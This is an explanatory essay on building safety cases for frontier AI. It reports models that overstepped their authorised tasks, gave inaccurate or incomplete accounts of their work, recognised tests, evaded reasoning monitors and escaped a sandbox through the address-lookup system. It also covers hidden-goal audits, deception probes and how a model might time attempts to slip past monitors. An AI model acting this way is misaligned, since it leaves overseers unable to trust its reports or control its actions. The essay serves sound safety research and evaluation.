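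But retraining corrects only mistakes that somebody recognises. User ratings made GPT-4o too flattering, and more of them would not have fixed it, because the users liked the flattery. Christiano accepts that a world of low-stakes decisions could still go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that people can't understand. A commenter on the post replies that existing techniques have mostly solved the low-stakes problem, and that abrupt, irreversible harm is now the main worry. That is plausible for work that people can check, such as code that has to pass tests, but less so for advice whose effects take years to appear.

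### Arguing from several kinds of evidence

When a mistake can't be undone, developers need good evidence before they take the risk. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, studied how they could write a safety case for AI, like those for driverless cars. They describe four kinds of argument:

| Argument | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause a catastrophe |
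| Control | The model might try, but the safeguards would stop it |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but won't |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge that a much more powerful system is safe |

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough both to develop and to deploy.

The argument from inability is the easiest to test, because testers can help the model as much as they like and see whether it succeeds. But the argument stops applying as models improve. OpenAI can't make it about hacking by GPT-6 Astra, because it rates the model as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

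Testers can also measure how well the safeguards work. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025), including researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describe a hypothetical company that wants to show that an AI agent won't smuggle out its confidential data. A red team, which plays the attacker, makes a model try to smuggle data out of a copy of the company's systems, and the company measures how often the safeguards stop it.

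This avoids having to know how often the model would misbehave by itself. If monitors catch each attempt with probability c, and the company shuts the model down at the first catch, the average number of successful thefts before then is

(1 − c)/c.

For c = 90% this is 0.11, and for c = 99% it is 0.01, whether the model tries once a day or once a year. The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of being caught and that the company acts immediately. A capable model might instead wait until it expects the monitors to miss it, or many copies might act at the same moment.

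OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers told it to sabotage a task. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that OpenAI is too confident about what Astra can't do, including hiding messages this way, and that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

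If safeguards can fail, the safety case depends more on the model being trustworthy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at AISI, 2025) outlines how an AI company might argue that a model it uses for internal research is trustworthy. The company trains the model by having copies of it argue against each other in front of a judge, in the hope that false claims are easier to attack than to defend. The company then has to show that the model has learned to debate well, that good debaters are mostly honest, that the model stays honest after release, and that its use can tolerate some errors. The last condition is similar to Christiano's requirement of low stakes.

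OpenAI announced its own first steps on 28 September 2026 in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wants structured safety documents to be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the guidelines:

- Training should not reward models for cheating, and developers should set limits on test awareness that can block a run.
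- Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it.
- Copies of the model being trained should attack the sandbox, the isolated environment they run in, to find gaps.
- Developers should keep records that agents can't alter, and the monitoring system should be able to pause a run automatically.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run. The managers responsible for training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

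The guidelines cover training but not release. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new abilities bring new and complex behaviour. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls for rethinking AI safety cases from their foundations. A safety case holds only for a stated context. For a driverless taxi, the context is a set of streets and weather conditions, but people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything.

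One approach is to write a separate safety case for each setting, each relying mainly on different safeguards. OpenAI says it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure that a model is aligned. After release, the model needs access to the outside world to be useful, so OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on controls in the product. The safety case therefore depends more on test evidence after release, when a failure can also affect more people.

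### The release that tests stopped

Rejecting a model can take much less evidence. OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but shelved it on 28 September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had done worse than its predecessor in two unnamed safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

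A few hundred tasks can be enough for such a decision. If the old model misreports its work in 5% of test tasks and the new one in 10%, running about 340 tasks on each would give an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the new model is worse. OpenAI didn't have to estimate a rate of one in a million or prove that the model had a hidden goal.

The tests might still have been misleading, since models can behave worse in tests than in real work. OpenAI also had to weigh the benefit that GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, although persistence can lead an agent past its limits. But releasing a bad model puts customers at risk, while holding back a good one means losing some weeks of sales and useful work, so it makes sense to demand less evidence for stopping a release than for approving it.

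On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, and this time the tests had to support approval. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The new model was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading monitors of its written reasoning. Thezvi takes the similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened, because tests become more misleading as models recognise more of them.

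That doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is less aligned than GPT-6 Astra, but it makes a similar score weaker evidence of alignment. OpenAI had already addressed the general point in September, when it revised GPT-6 Astra's system card to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it alongside evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. OpenAI has since added stronger safeguards, but it gives no formula for weighing its alignment tests against those limits, so readers have to use their judgement.

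### Looking inside the model

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could provide evidence that a model can't fake by behaving well. OpenAI already uses a basic form of it, in which classifiers read the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. Help Net Security reports that the whole monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers, and that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

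Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that such a model would pass every behavioural test. A clean test record then leaves the chance at 10%. Now add an internal test that would detect nine out of ten such models and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

If the test detects half of such models, the chance falls only to about 5%. The developer therefore needs to know the detection rate, but has no set of models with naturally acquired hidden goals to measure it on.

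In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, using interpretability, tests of behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not. This is good evidence that access to more than a model's behaviour helps, but the researchers had planted the goal, and the successful teams could also search the data that taught it.

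Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, their classifier caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in their test settings. They still judged this insufficient as a robust defence. Like a model's written reasoning, internal signals could become less reliable if developers train the model until the classifier stops flagging it, because the model may learn to avoid detection and keep the behaviour.

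Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability alone will not reliably find deceptive AI, but is worth having as one safeguard among several. Its value in a safety case depends on whether it catches problems that behavioural tests miss.

### Proving that a system is safe

A mathematical proof could cover cases that no test contains. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

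Suppose an AI controls an insulin pump. The world model could be a set of equations for how insulin, food and exercise change blood sugar. The specification might allow dangerously low blood sugar on no more than one day in a million. A proof could then cover every combination of meals and exercise that the equations describe, but not the effects of a medicine that they leave out.

The obvious objection is that the world is much harder to specify than an aircraft function. A requirement for ground spoilers can refer to two sensor readings, but for an agent that writes emails and software, someone would have to define deception mathematically and model how its readers will react. Even in aviation, meeting the written requirements doesn't guarantee safety. The A320 that ran off the runway at Warsaw had software that met them.

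Supporters can reply that the world model doesn't have to be complete, because it can include wide margins of uncertainty and the guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm. They also expect AI to do much of the hard work. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, asked language models to write programs and prove that the programs met formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny and 27% in Lean. Thezvi mentions a claimed Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, made with Claude in November 2026. If models can write difficult proofs, the main obstacle becomes deciding what to prove.

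Formal proof looks most useful for the software that contains an AI. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, and "this program can't read that program's memory" is much easier to define than "this model is honest". A verified sandbox could have closed some of the routes that OpenAI's agents used. But the agent that got out on 20 September went through the system that looks up internet addresses, so a proof would have helped there only if its specification covered that system.

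### How much risk is acceptable?

Proofs and safety cases both need a target. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggested that a company might have to show that its total chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime is below 0.25%.

If a company releases 20 dangerous models, each model's share of the allowed risk of catastrophe is about 1 in 8,000. Suppose that assessors are 99% sure of the argument that a model is safe, and think the chance of catastrophe would be 10% if the argument is wrong. Their doubt about the argument alone adds a risk of 1 in 1,000, eight times the model's share. Confidence in the argument therefore limits how low a risk anyone can claim, as it does with expert estimates of software reliability.

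British officials could base aviation's target on the accidents aircraft were already having, but nobody can do the same for a catastrophe that has never happened. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using numerical risk limits to help set capability limits, and relying mainly on the capability limits to make decisions, because risk estimates are still unreliable.

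Companies mostly set safety standards without numbers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability without using probabilities. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could open new ones. Each level requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes a company's commitment to explain how it has reduced the risks from misaligned goals to "acceptable levels", also without a number.

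On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is the same as if there were eight equally likely options.

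Everyone could calculate perplexity, but it doesn't measure the chance of harm. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

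### Is there enough time?

Greenblatt gave the 0.25% figure while arguing that companies probably won't reach such a standard if very powerful AI arrives within a few years. They would need to protect models from theft by determined governments, and to show either that a model isn't secretly working against them or that it would fail if it tried. Greenblatt didn't expect earlier AI systems to speed up this work enough. Nor did Greenblatt expect a company that couldn't meet the standard to stop while its rivals carried on.

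Recent events give some support to the more hopeful view that companies will sometimes slow down without being forced to. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, even though this weakened its competitive position. Anthropic delayed the start of training for new models by six weeks, though it said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents.

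But the pauses were short. OpenAI resumed training after cutting its models off from the internet, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after dropping GPT-6.1. One reason OpenAI gives for common standards is that a company loses out by pausing alone, which is much the same problem that Greenblatt described. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI also wants the standards to define what counts as high-quality evidence. Its November proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

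Researchers who share Greenblatt's doubts can still try to reduce the risk with measures that fall short of a full safety case, such as better monitoring and tests with deliberately misbehaving models. Those measures may soon have to work on AI that speeds up its own development. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rated High for AI self-improvement.
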